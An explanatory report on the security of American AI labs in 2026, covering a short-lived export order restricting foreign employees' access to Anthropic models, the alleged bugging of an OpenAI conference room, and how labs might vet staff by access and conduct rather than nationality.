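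Amodei and other senior people spent much of those weeks in talks with officials, and technical staff joined them in Washington. There is no public estimate of how much research Anthropic lost as a result. The company also hasn't said how many of its employees were foreign persons or whether any resigned over the order.

The order covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An engineer on a visa was barred from Mythos 5 for two working weeks and from Fable 5 for a few days longer, but could still write code, attend meetings and work with Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

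To satisfy the government, Anthropic had to build a better safeguard for Fable 5, but until 30 June its foreign staff could not use the model without a licence. If the company followed the order strictly, some of the people best qualified to test the new safeguard could not do so on Fable 5 itself.

### The terms for ending the order

The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

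Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, and computing power to test them with.

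The government gave up this order but kept all the powers behind it, a result that the title of Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes well.

### What the government did next

In June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. That restriction determined which organisations could use the model and included no reported rule on the nationality of OpenAI's staff.

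Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had sent or would send similar letters to other companies, and whether it had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

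Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered part of this at a hearing in July. He said other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, because "is informed" letters don't require the same process as licence decisions (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of the letters in general, but Lutnick had also relied on the act's emerging-technology section, the section the four members had asked about.

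Kessler also told the committee that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't cooperate with the voluntary process in the June executive order. He expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but announced none about foreign employees.

A lack of news about another such order would be only weak evidence that none had been issued. The government doesn't publish "is informed" letters, and the public learned of this one because a popular product disappeared. A letter about an unreleased model would affect only the lab's own staff, so outsiders might not hear of it for months.

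### What the 18 days show about cost

The most visible harm was to customers. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so Americans lost access to the models too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies using the models had a similar problem, because a foreign contractor may never log in to Claude but still use it through an internal tool or an automated agent. Any nationality rule for a public AI product will be very disruptive until companies can check who is using it.

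A rule for employees alone would be much easier to comply with, because Anthropic knows who works for it and has to check that they are allowed to work in the United States. It could have blocked only its foreign employees' accounts. The global shutdown is therefore poor evidence against a ban that applies only to employees.

Such a ban would have other drawbacks. Just Security notes that each deemed-export licence application covers one foreign person, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. If a fifth of Anthropic's employees were foreign persons, the company would have needed about 600 licences to let them use its products, and perhaps another 600 when it released a new model under the same restrictions.

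Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, went further and suggested that applying the order to every lab might make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them. That's an exaggeration, since labs could apply for licences or reorganise their teams. But they would work more slowly, and some would have to take people off the projects those people know best.

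The episode can't show how large the slowdown would be. It lasted only 18 days, and a researcher who loses one model for that long can usually find something else to do, whereas a permanent ban would force the same person to change teams or employers. Comparing American and foreign staff over that period might have helped, but Anthropic did not say whether its American employees could still use the two models internally. If they couldn't, both groups had lost the same access and there was no difference to measure.

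The order also can't show how many researchers would leave under a lasting ban. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Few people would move their families to China over a rule that ended so quickly, so Marcus could be right about a lasting ban even if nobody left. The physicist Yao Shunyu resigned from Anthropic in 2025 partly because of the company's statements about China, and being locked out of its models would presumably bother people more than those statements did.

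The security benefit is equally hard to judge. No official has named an attack or theft that the order prevented. With both models off, no one outside the company could use them, including foreign spies. If the shutdown did stop an attack, that would support turning off dangerous models, but it would be weak evidence on whether excluding foreign employees makes a lab safer.

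## The October 2026 arrest at OpenAI and other leaks that a ban on Chinese staff would not stop

On 9 October 2026 FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room where the company's executives meet. Alfozan is a Saudi national with a green card, so a ban on Chinese nationals would not have kept him out of OpenAI. Neither would a rule against foreign persons like the one the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027.

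### The device behind the television

On 30 September, an OpenAI team that searches the company's offices for listening devices found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

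People often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to enter it or to join those meetings. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, after five years at Meta, and according to his X profile he worked on the company's platform for AI agents.

Investigators say that from 24 to 30 September he used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build an audio recorder that would start when someone spoke, allow live listening through a browser and encrypt its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He also allegedly used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and where OpenAI's leaders met outside partners.

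OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it was designed to evade detection. The alleged questions make it sound home-made, and the device in the FBI's photograph carries the Seeed Studio brand, which sells electronics to hobbyists. The device could be both sophisticated and home-made. If the allegations are true, an engineer with a chatbot and some cheap parts can now make a bug with features that once required a specialist.

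Prosecutors later said they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The device behind the television was in place for only about two days, so it can't have made recordings from earlier in the month. If the files are what prosecutors say they are, the recording went on for weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

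### How OpenAI identified a suspect

OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the device, find out where it came from and identify the employee who planted it, as Tucker reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). The company gave no details of how the models did this, and it has an obvious interest in advertising them.

Most of the evidence in the criminal complaint is more ordinary. The conference room had no camera when the device was placed there, but cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room on nearly a dozen occasions in September. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him on 5 October coming in and checking behind the television. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag in another room. Staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

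Before firing him on 9 October, OpenAI suspended his network access, took back his equipment, placed him on leave and restricted which parts of the office he could enter. It is unclear whether the restrictions began before or after his visit on 5 October. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, treats that visit as a continued breakdown in security, but OpenAI may have let him back in on purpose, because it was coordinating with the FBI and film of him looking for the device was useful evidence.

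On 13 October OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about what a thief would most want, but the statement came only four days after the arrest and did not cover research that people discussed aloud. Prosecutors have since said that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's statement could still be accurate, because those files may not have included weights or code.

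### Unlawful interception, not espionage

Alfozan faces one count of "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications. Prosecutors have to prove that he deliberately bugged conversations or tried to, but not that anyone mentioned a trade secret or that he meant to share the recordings. This made the charge practical to bring nine days after the discovery, when investigators had a device and film of the suspect but no known recipient.

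The maximum sentence is five years in prison, half the maximum for trade secret theft and a third of the maximum for economic espionage. Attorney General Todd Blanche nevertheless called the case an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications", and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with theft or spying, but they could still do so. In Linwei Ding's case, they added the espionage counts 11 months after the first indictment.

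Most of the evidence about Saudi Arabia emerged when the two sides argued over bail. The main points for the prosecution were:

- Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture there. He replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested.
- He had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for his family for 12 October.
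- His wife and baby son left the United States the day after his arrest, on a one-way ticket that a Saudi military official had booked.
- The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail, whatever the amount.

The defence said he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation because the couple planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). His lawyers also said the military official was related to his wife by marriage and that she had left because of a visa problem (箫雨, 2026, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*).

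The judge, Alex Tse, refused to release Alfozan on 19 October. He doubted that a bond would keep Alfozan from fleeing, since his government might repay the money. On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan had to put up $500,000 of a $1 million bond, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Jury selection is due to start on 20 January.

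His lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over and that many of the recordings included discussions of possible trade secrets. Both can be true, because a recording can contain a secret without showing what the person who made it planned to do with it.

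The known contacts are consistent with either spying for Saudi Arabia or an engineer hoping to bring something valuable to a well-paid job in Riyadh. The difference greatly affects what prosecutors can charge, but it matters much less to OpenAI, which would have lost the same information either way.

### The argument about foreign staff

The arrest set off an argument about whether American AI companies should rely so heavily on foreign staff. In the Washington Post article *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (15 October), Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report that some technology leaders see this reliance as a national-security risk, while others think the United States can win the AI race only by recruiting more of the world's best people. They also report that President Trump had given national medals to six technology leaders the week before,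 five of them immigrants.

Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, took the second view in April, six months before the arrest. She called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and wanted an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them. OpenAI's critics can now quote her remarks against the company.

Alfozan's case is awkward for both sides. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, held a green card since 2020 and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. On paper, he was the kind of person Mulligan wanted to keep. If the immigration process had been faster, he might already have been a US citizen when he allegedly planted the device.

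But a slower process would not have protected OpenAI either, because he could work there without citizenship. Mulligan's proposal could also improve security in some cases. A researcher who doesn't depend on a visa has less to lose by reporting a threat or a suspicious offer, and the government can more easily clear a citizen for sensitive work. But a citizen could still have a relative abroad or receive a tempting job offer, so a lab would still need to watch for both.

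His case also shows a practical problem with country lists. Saudi Arabia is a US security partner, so a ban on nationals of adversary countries would presumably not have covered him. If officials added Saudi Arabia now, they would be responding to one unproven accusation, and the next defendant could be from any other country.

The table applies three possible hiring rules to Alfozan and to two people whom juries convicted of stealing secrets, Ding and the chemist Xiaorong You.

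| Rule | Alfozan | Ding | You |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Chinese nationals | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| No foreign persons | Allowed | Barred until he got a green card | Allowed |
| US citizens only | Barred until naturalised | Barred | Allowed |

The citizens-only rule does best, but it would exclude every researcher with a visa or green card, from every country. Excluding most green-card holders would also break the law against citizenship-status discrimination unless the government required it. The rule also would not have excluded You, who was already an American citizen.

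### From one American lab to another

Some alleged thefts involve no foreign country. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential material about its Grok chatbot. Li had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

The next month xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to get its trade secrets. A judge dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026 (Stempel, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). That ruling concerned OpenAI, so it doesn't settle whether Li took anything.

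Whatever Li's citizenship, a ban on Chinese nationals would not stop this kind of leak, because engineers of every nationality move between American labs. Such leaks matter even if the only concern is China. A secret that goes from xAI to OpenAI stays in the United States, but a second company then has to protect it, and a thief can target whichever of the two has weaker security. An employee who can copy files for a new job could also copy them for a foreign buyer.

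### Getting in from outside

An outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the intruder took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

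The theft shows how an outsider can get algorithmic secrets without stealing a model. Researchers write to colleagues about what they are trying, what worked and what didn't, and a stolen login can expose months of these conversations. Excluding Chinese nationals would leave fewer accounts to steal, but any remaining employee's account could still be stolen. OpenAI reported the recording device to the FBI after finding it, so it has at least become quicker to involve the authorities.

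Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't require a break-in. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The suspicious exchanges Anthropic had counted earlier averaged under 700 per account, few enough that many of the accounts might have looked like those of busy customers.

Dismissing every Chinese national at a lab would not close any of those accounts. The lab can instead check who its customers are, look for patterns across accounts and limit how much of a model's reasoning it shows. But honest customers may then face more checks and get less useful answers.

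### Why insiders would still matter

Someone who favours a ban can fairly reply that a lab should not ignore one route because others are open. Each route adds to the total risk. The routes also yield different things:

- Distillation yields only a partial copy of a released model.
- An intruder who reads internal messages may learn about methods, but may not know which of them the lab still uses.
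- An employee with the right access can take the weights of an unreleased model, or explain which of ten documented methods actually worked.

A foreign intelligence service that wanted an unreleased model would therefore get little from distillation. It could try to hack the lab, but that should become harder as security improves. An employee's help would then be more useful, so insiders may matter most at the labs that are best defended against outsiders.

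Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. If a lab has a 10% chance each year of losing something vital to hackers and a 5% chance of losing it through an insider, halving the insider risk cuts the combined risk by about 16%. If the lab first reduces the hacking risk to 1%, halving the insider risk cuts the remaining combined risk by about 42%. Halving the insider risk would help even more if thieves who could no longer hack the lab tried to recruit its staff instead.

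This is a good argument for protecting labs against insiders, but it supports a ban on Chinese nationals only to the extent that they account for the insider risk. A ban would remove some of the employees whom Chinese intelligence can most easily pressure through relatives in China. It would achieve little if recruiters could easily switch to people like Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist with no Chinese heritage who hid his involvement in a Chinese talent programme, and more if they depend heavily on family ties and a shared language. There are too few public cases to show which is closer to the truth.

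## Vetting staff by access and conduct instead of nationality

A lab that keeps hiring Chinese nationals still has to decide who can copy its model weights, read its training methods and run its most dangerous unreleased models. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have made similar decisions for decades using technology control plans, which are written rules on who can access export-controlled technology. An article in Just Security argues that frontier labs should adapt these plans and vet people more thoroughly the more damage they could do.

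### A control plan in an AI lab

The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A lab writing one would first have to list what it owns and estimate how much harm each loss would do. The weights of an unreleased model and unpublished training methods would be near the top. An office calendar would probably be near the bottom, but harmless-looking systems need some thought too, because the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly used a productivity tool to find out where executives met.

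The lab would then work out who needs each item and block everyone else. An engineer who teaches a model to use a web browser runs the model many times a day but rarely needs to copy its weights. The lab can keep the weights on guarded servers and let the engineer send requests to those servers.

The table gives the three levels of vetting that Just Security proposes, with an example of a control that would suit each.

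| What the person can do | Vetting | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no need for controlled information | Check immigration status and government lists of restricted people | Block access to weights and sensitive tests |
| Query unreleased models, or test what models know about weapons or hacking | Also review the person's contacts with certain countries | Record what they ask the models and what the models answer |
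| Copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards | Also use a detailed questionnaire and keep checking after hiring | Require a second person to approve each transfer |

For the top level of access, labs could borrow the guidelines that federal agencies use for security clearances, which include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Most employees would never face questions this intrusive.

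Companies in other industries mainly log who opened which file. An AI lab also needs to log what staff ask its models and what the models answer, because a model can produce sensitive information that isn't in any file. Someone testing an internal version with few safeguards might ask about a weapon and get an answer that counts as controlled technology. These records would deter misuse and give the lab evidence if it had to report a violation. They would also reveal a lot about unreleased models, so the lab would have to guard them closely.

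Access limits do little to stop a person whose job requires the access, as Linwei Ding's did at Google. To stop him, Google had to notice his behaviour, such as his uploads and second job, and none of those signs depended on his nationality. Google's monitoring missed them, so a good plan also has to be carried out well.

### The substantive-contacts test

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military technology, include a test based on people's ties as well as their nationality. Under section 126.18, an approved foreign company can share unclassified American defence technology with employees from other countries without asking the department about each one. The employees need either a security clearance from the country where the company operates or screening by the company, along with a non-disclosure agreement.

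A company that does its own screening must look for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. The eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lists these:

- regular travel to the country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from there
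- a residence there
- a salary or other continuing payment from there
- other acts that suggest the person might pass the technology on

Nationality alone does not bar anyone under this test. An engineer who left China as a child and has no remaining ties there could pass, while a French colleague on a Chinese company's payroll could fail.

The State Department introduced the test in 2011. According to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011), the department's earlier rules had in effect forced foreign companies to collect employees' nationalities and countries of birth, which conflicted with human-rights, privacy and labour laws abroad. One critic wanted the department to drop the idea of substantive contacts and clarify its definition of a foreign person instead, but the department refused in its Federal Register reply (2011).

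The test is a weaker precedent for American labs than Just Security's summary suggests. It applies to employees of foreign companies, not American ones. Under the current wording, a company can use the test only where local law prevents it from using a separate, nationality-based exemption. That exemption covers people who are citizens only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland.

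The test also treats China more harshly than most countries. Anyone with substantive contacts with people from China, or from seven other countries including Iran and North Korea, is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

Read literally, the list could cover a researcher who phones their mother in Chengdu, or an American who has lunch with a Chinese colleague in San Francisco. A lab that copied the wording would flag most of its Chinese staff and many other people. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls calls the test "a discretionary standard" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* and leaves companies to make the first judgement. Companies have to screen only the people who need access. The result depends heavily on who applies the test and how much they know about ordinary family life.

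Narrower questions would work better. A lab could ask about outside jobs, foreign payments and requests for technical information. These questions would have covered Ding's job with a Chinese start-up and the Chinese grants received by the chemist Xiaorong You, who was a US citizen. Either might have lied, but an employer can prove a lie about a second job much more easily than a theft, and can dismiss someone for the lie.

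A country list would still have gaps. Alfozan was in contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him, and Saudi Arabia is not among the eight countries.

### Where nationality still decides

No vetting plan can override federal export law, so a Chinese national without a green card may still need a licence, even with a clean record.

Nationality determines who has to apply, but the decision depends partly on the individual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) asks for the person's full history of education, jobs, research and military service, an explanation for any gap, and ties to the United States, such as family or property. The employer attaches its control plan. The bureau's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions.

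The employer must then report each year on the person's immigration and employment status. A green card ends the requirement, even though it doesn't change the person's relatives, bank account or knowledge.

The military rules are stricter, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lists China under a "policy of denial." A lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under the Commerce Department's rules or the State Department's. Just Security therefore suggests that labs may need to keep some employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model. This would still exclude people by nationality, but only from a few jobs rather than from using the models in general.

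### Why a good check mostly flags innocent people

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and two of them are passing secrets. The lab screens everyone with a check that flags 80% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent.

| Group | Employees | Flagged on average | Missed or cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing secrets | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Innocent | 998 | 49.9 | 948.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 51.5 | 948.5 |

The check flags about 52 people, of whom only one or two are spies, so anyone it flags has about a 3% chance of being one. Its error rate is fairly low, but there are so many innocent employees that it wrongly flags far more people than it catches.

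If the lab dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 50 innocent people and still have a 36% chance of employing at least one of the two spies, assuming the check catches or misses each spy independently. A flagged person would be as likely to be guilty as innocent only if the check wrongly flagged about one innocent employee in 600.

Screening only Chinese nationals could help investigators decide where to look first, but most of the people flagged would be innocent, and the lab would miss any spy of another nationality. Suppose there are 250 Chinese nationals and both spies are among them, which is the best case for this proposal. The check would then flag 14 people, and each would have about an 11% chance of being guilty, which is higher than if the lab screened everyone.

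If a second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would reduce the 52 to about four, of whom one would probably be guilty. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistakes. A researcher with parents in Shanghai and a brother in a state-owned company might fail both for the same reasons.

A flag can justify a conversation or a closer look at someone's downloads, but it is a poor reason to fire them. Innocent people can also look guilty when they answer questions about their contacts. In 2014 federal agents investigated Sherry Chen, a Chinese American hydrologist at the National Weather Service. They asked when she had last seen a former classmate, and she said she thought it was 2011, but it was 2012. Prosecutors charged her with making a false statement but later dropped all the charges, according to the *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026). A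 long questionnaire about foreign contacts would produce many mistakes like hers, mostly from people with the most contacts to remember.

Limiting everyone's access avoids most of this because the lab doesn't have to guess who is guilty. If only 30 of the 1,000 employees can copy the weights, and the spies are no more likely than anyone else to be among them, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of the two spies can. If each transfer needs a second person's approval, a spy among the 30 would also need an accomplice or a careless colleague. The other 970 employees lose some access without being accused of anything.

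The lab also has the resources to vet 30 people properly. The same check would wrongly flag only one or two of them, so an experienced investigator could interview each one and hear their side.

The 6% figure is too optimistic if spies seek the most sensitive jobs or foreign agencies recruit people who already hold them. Access limits also protect model weights better than ideas. A lab can keep researchers from copying files they don't need, but if it keeps them from hearing about one another's experiments, they will repeat each other's failures.

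### California's rules on background checks

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) restricts background reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. Under California's *Civil Code section 1786.16*, an employer that orders such a report from an outside agency must tell the person in a separate written notice, describe the scope of the investigation and get their written consent. It must also offer them a copy and, if they want one, send it within three business days of receiving the report. A company that breaks these rules can owe the person their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, according to the *2010 California Code* (2010).

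Lyons, the former CIA officer who testified to the Senate in April, said this law in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. He wants Congress to override it.

He overstates the problem. The law doesn't forbid the checks. Its notice, consent and copying rules don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. Those rules apply to an employer's own inquiries only if it gathers certain public records, such as arrests and court judgments, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). As the law is written, a lab's security staff could still ask employees about outside jobs or investigate suspicious downloads without giving them a report.

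Lyons has a stronger point about applicants and trusted employees whom nobody suspects yet. A lab that wants an outside firm to examine their foreign ties has to warn them, and a spy could learn from a copy of the report what the investigators had missed. But the copy also lets innocent people correct mistakes, and they make up about 97% of those flagged in the hypothetical example. Just Security suggests that Congress override procedures only where necessary, and only for defined sensitive jobs. That seems better than removing the protection for every applicant at a technology company.

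Toner told the Senate that companies need a "scalpel" to identify individuals who should not have access to important secrets and to monitor those who have it. She also wanted fewer legal obstacles to vetting.

Discrimination law affects how a lab can vet its staff. If it asks only Chinese-born engineers about their relatives, it treats them differently because of national origin. Its legal risk is lower if it asks everyone who can copy model weights the same questions, including the Americans. Even then, the vetting could disadvantage people of Chinese origin far more often than others, and Title VII can require the employer to show that it is job-related and necessary. A lab could show this much more easily for 30 people with access to weights than for its whole staff.

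### Government help with vetting

On 5 June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing AI companies. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and improving the security of data centres.

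The memorandum doesn't specify which employees the agencies would vet, what they would look for or whether nationality would count. It doesn't require companies to take part or to act on the results.

Government agencies could provide information that no lab can get on its own. A private investigator might find that an applicant once worked for a small consultancy in Hangzhou, while an intelligence agency might know that the consultancy recruits for China's Ministry of State Security. Just Security suggests that the government could keep such information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This arrangement would also reduce the conflict with California's disclosure rules.

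The drawback is that a researcher might lose a job without learning why. If the agency has confused two people with the same name, neither the researcher nor the lab can spot the mistake. The China Initiative's failed prosecutions are a good reason not to assume federal investigators can tell ordinary academic ties from spying. A recommendation would be less dangerous if the lab used it only to decide access to a particular project, and if someone independent could review the evidence.

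A lab should be careful about relying on a recommendation for legal protection. Title VII's national-security exception depends on a government requirement, and a voluntary partnership probably doesn't create one.

Lyons would go further and require counterintelligence assessments and foreign-influence checks for every federal contractor and grant recipient. That would cover a huge number of people who have no access to anything worth stealing, so almost everyone the checks flagged would be innocent.

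### What labs do now

The leading labs have been hiring people who did security work for the government. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, its global head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency. OpenAI also keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to a Financial Times report cited by Constantin.

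Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to watch its own staff. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council, whose members include former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

These measures resemble parts of a control plan, but the companies' public descriptions are too vague to judge how well they work. The descriptions omit how many people have access to weights, how many fail vetting and how often a flagged employee turns out to be innocent. Companies can also announce a famous adviser more easily than a rule that inconveniences senior researchers.

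The recorder in OpenAI's conference room shows that having an access policy is different from enforcing it, since Alfozan allegedly entered the room without authorization. The office search would have found the device no matter who planted it.

Anthropic has found false identities among its job applicants, and a ban on Chinese nationals would also fail to stop any applicant whose false documents are from another country. Any vetting therefore has to start by confirming who the person is.

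### SpaceX's rule for its suppliers

Reports in the summer of 2026 made it sound as though SpaceX had already banned Chinese staff. The full title of Rochefort's *Une véritable purge* (2026) translates as a claim that SpaceX no longer tolerates any Chinese component or employee. Elon Musk's frontier AI lab, xAI, had merged into SpaceX in February, so readers could easily assume that the reported ban covered its researchers.

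The original report, by Nikkei Asia, was about suppliers. According to a Chinese-language summary, 凤凰网's *从零件设备到员工，SpaceX要求全面剔除中国因素* (2026), SpaceX told suppliers not to employ or assign Chinese citizens at sites that make its products, and sent teams to check. One executive said SpaceX wanted managers and staff from China removed from its projects, even at factories outside China, and warned that it would otherwise place no orders. Another said engineers sent to support SpaceX could not be Chinese citizens. The summary doesn't mention SpaceX's AI staff.

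Other evidence suggests that the AI business has its own rules. When xAI and SpaceX merged, xAI told its staff that, because of regulations, they could not enter SpaceX's internal sites or work directly with its employees without approval (Briefly, *XAI shares Q&A with staff on what they can expect*). In May, Musk invited "world-class engineers and physicists" to apply to the AI division, now called SpaceXAI, and gave no nationality limit (The American Bazaar, 2026). A short social media post wouldn't necessarily mention one, so this doesn't prove that SpaceXAI hires Chinese nationals for every job. But no public report shows that the supplier rule applies to its researchers.

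The Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly discouraging and rejecting job applicants who were refugees or had asylum, even though export law lets them see controlled technology on the same terms as citizens, as Wilson Sonsini explains. The department later dropped the case, so it set no precedent on how far a rocket company can restrict hiring. The separation between SpaceX and xAI staff is a better model for other labs because it keeps people away from technology they don't need, regardless of where they were born.

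### How much weight nationality should get

People who want nationality to count in vetting argue that a person's vulnerability to coercion depends on it, so ignoring it leaves out useful information. This is a reasonable argument for asking applicants for the most sensitive access about their family and travel, but a weaker one for deciding access by citizenship, because naturalised Americans can have relatives in China too.

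Miles Brundage is among those who put basic security first. Stronger access controls protect a lab from a Chinese intelligence officer, a Saudi engineer, a bitter American employee and a hacker with a stolen password, without the lab having to predict which it will face. OpenAI and Anthropic still have large gaps in their security, so they can probably improve it more cheaply than by replacing part of their research staff. But basic security can't stop an authorised researcher from describing a training method over dinner, so a lab still has to consider whom it trusts.

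Others, such as the AI researcher Susan Zhang, see talk of coercion as cover for bias. No public case shows such coercion at an American AI lab, and people of Chinese descent have good reason to be wary after the China Initiative. John Yang, who leads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, accepts that Chinese espionage is a real problem, but he told a House committee that a strategy is unjust and ineffective if it can't distinguish a scientist with family in China from a Chinese agent.

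Chinese officials have threatened relatives in other cases, so the worry about coercion isn't only a pretext. A lab can show that it is sincere by asking staff, including US citizens, the same questions about every country whose government threatens people's families. It can also offer help to employees who face such threats. A policy that checks only for Chinese passports and offers frightened employees no help looks much more like the bias that Zhang describes.

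Lyons, who takes the threat from China seriously, told senators that Chinese nationals are often the system's first victims. He proposed letting Chinese researchers who come under pressure report it, cooperate with the authorities and receive protection instead of prosecution. He also wanted rewards or immigration benefits for people who expose recruitment networks. A lab could start more simply by naming someone whom employees can tell about a threat without automatically losing their access or their job. An employee who expects to be fired for having a vulnerable family has a strong reason to keep the threat secret.
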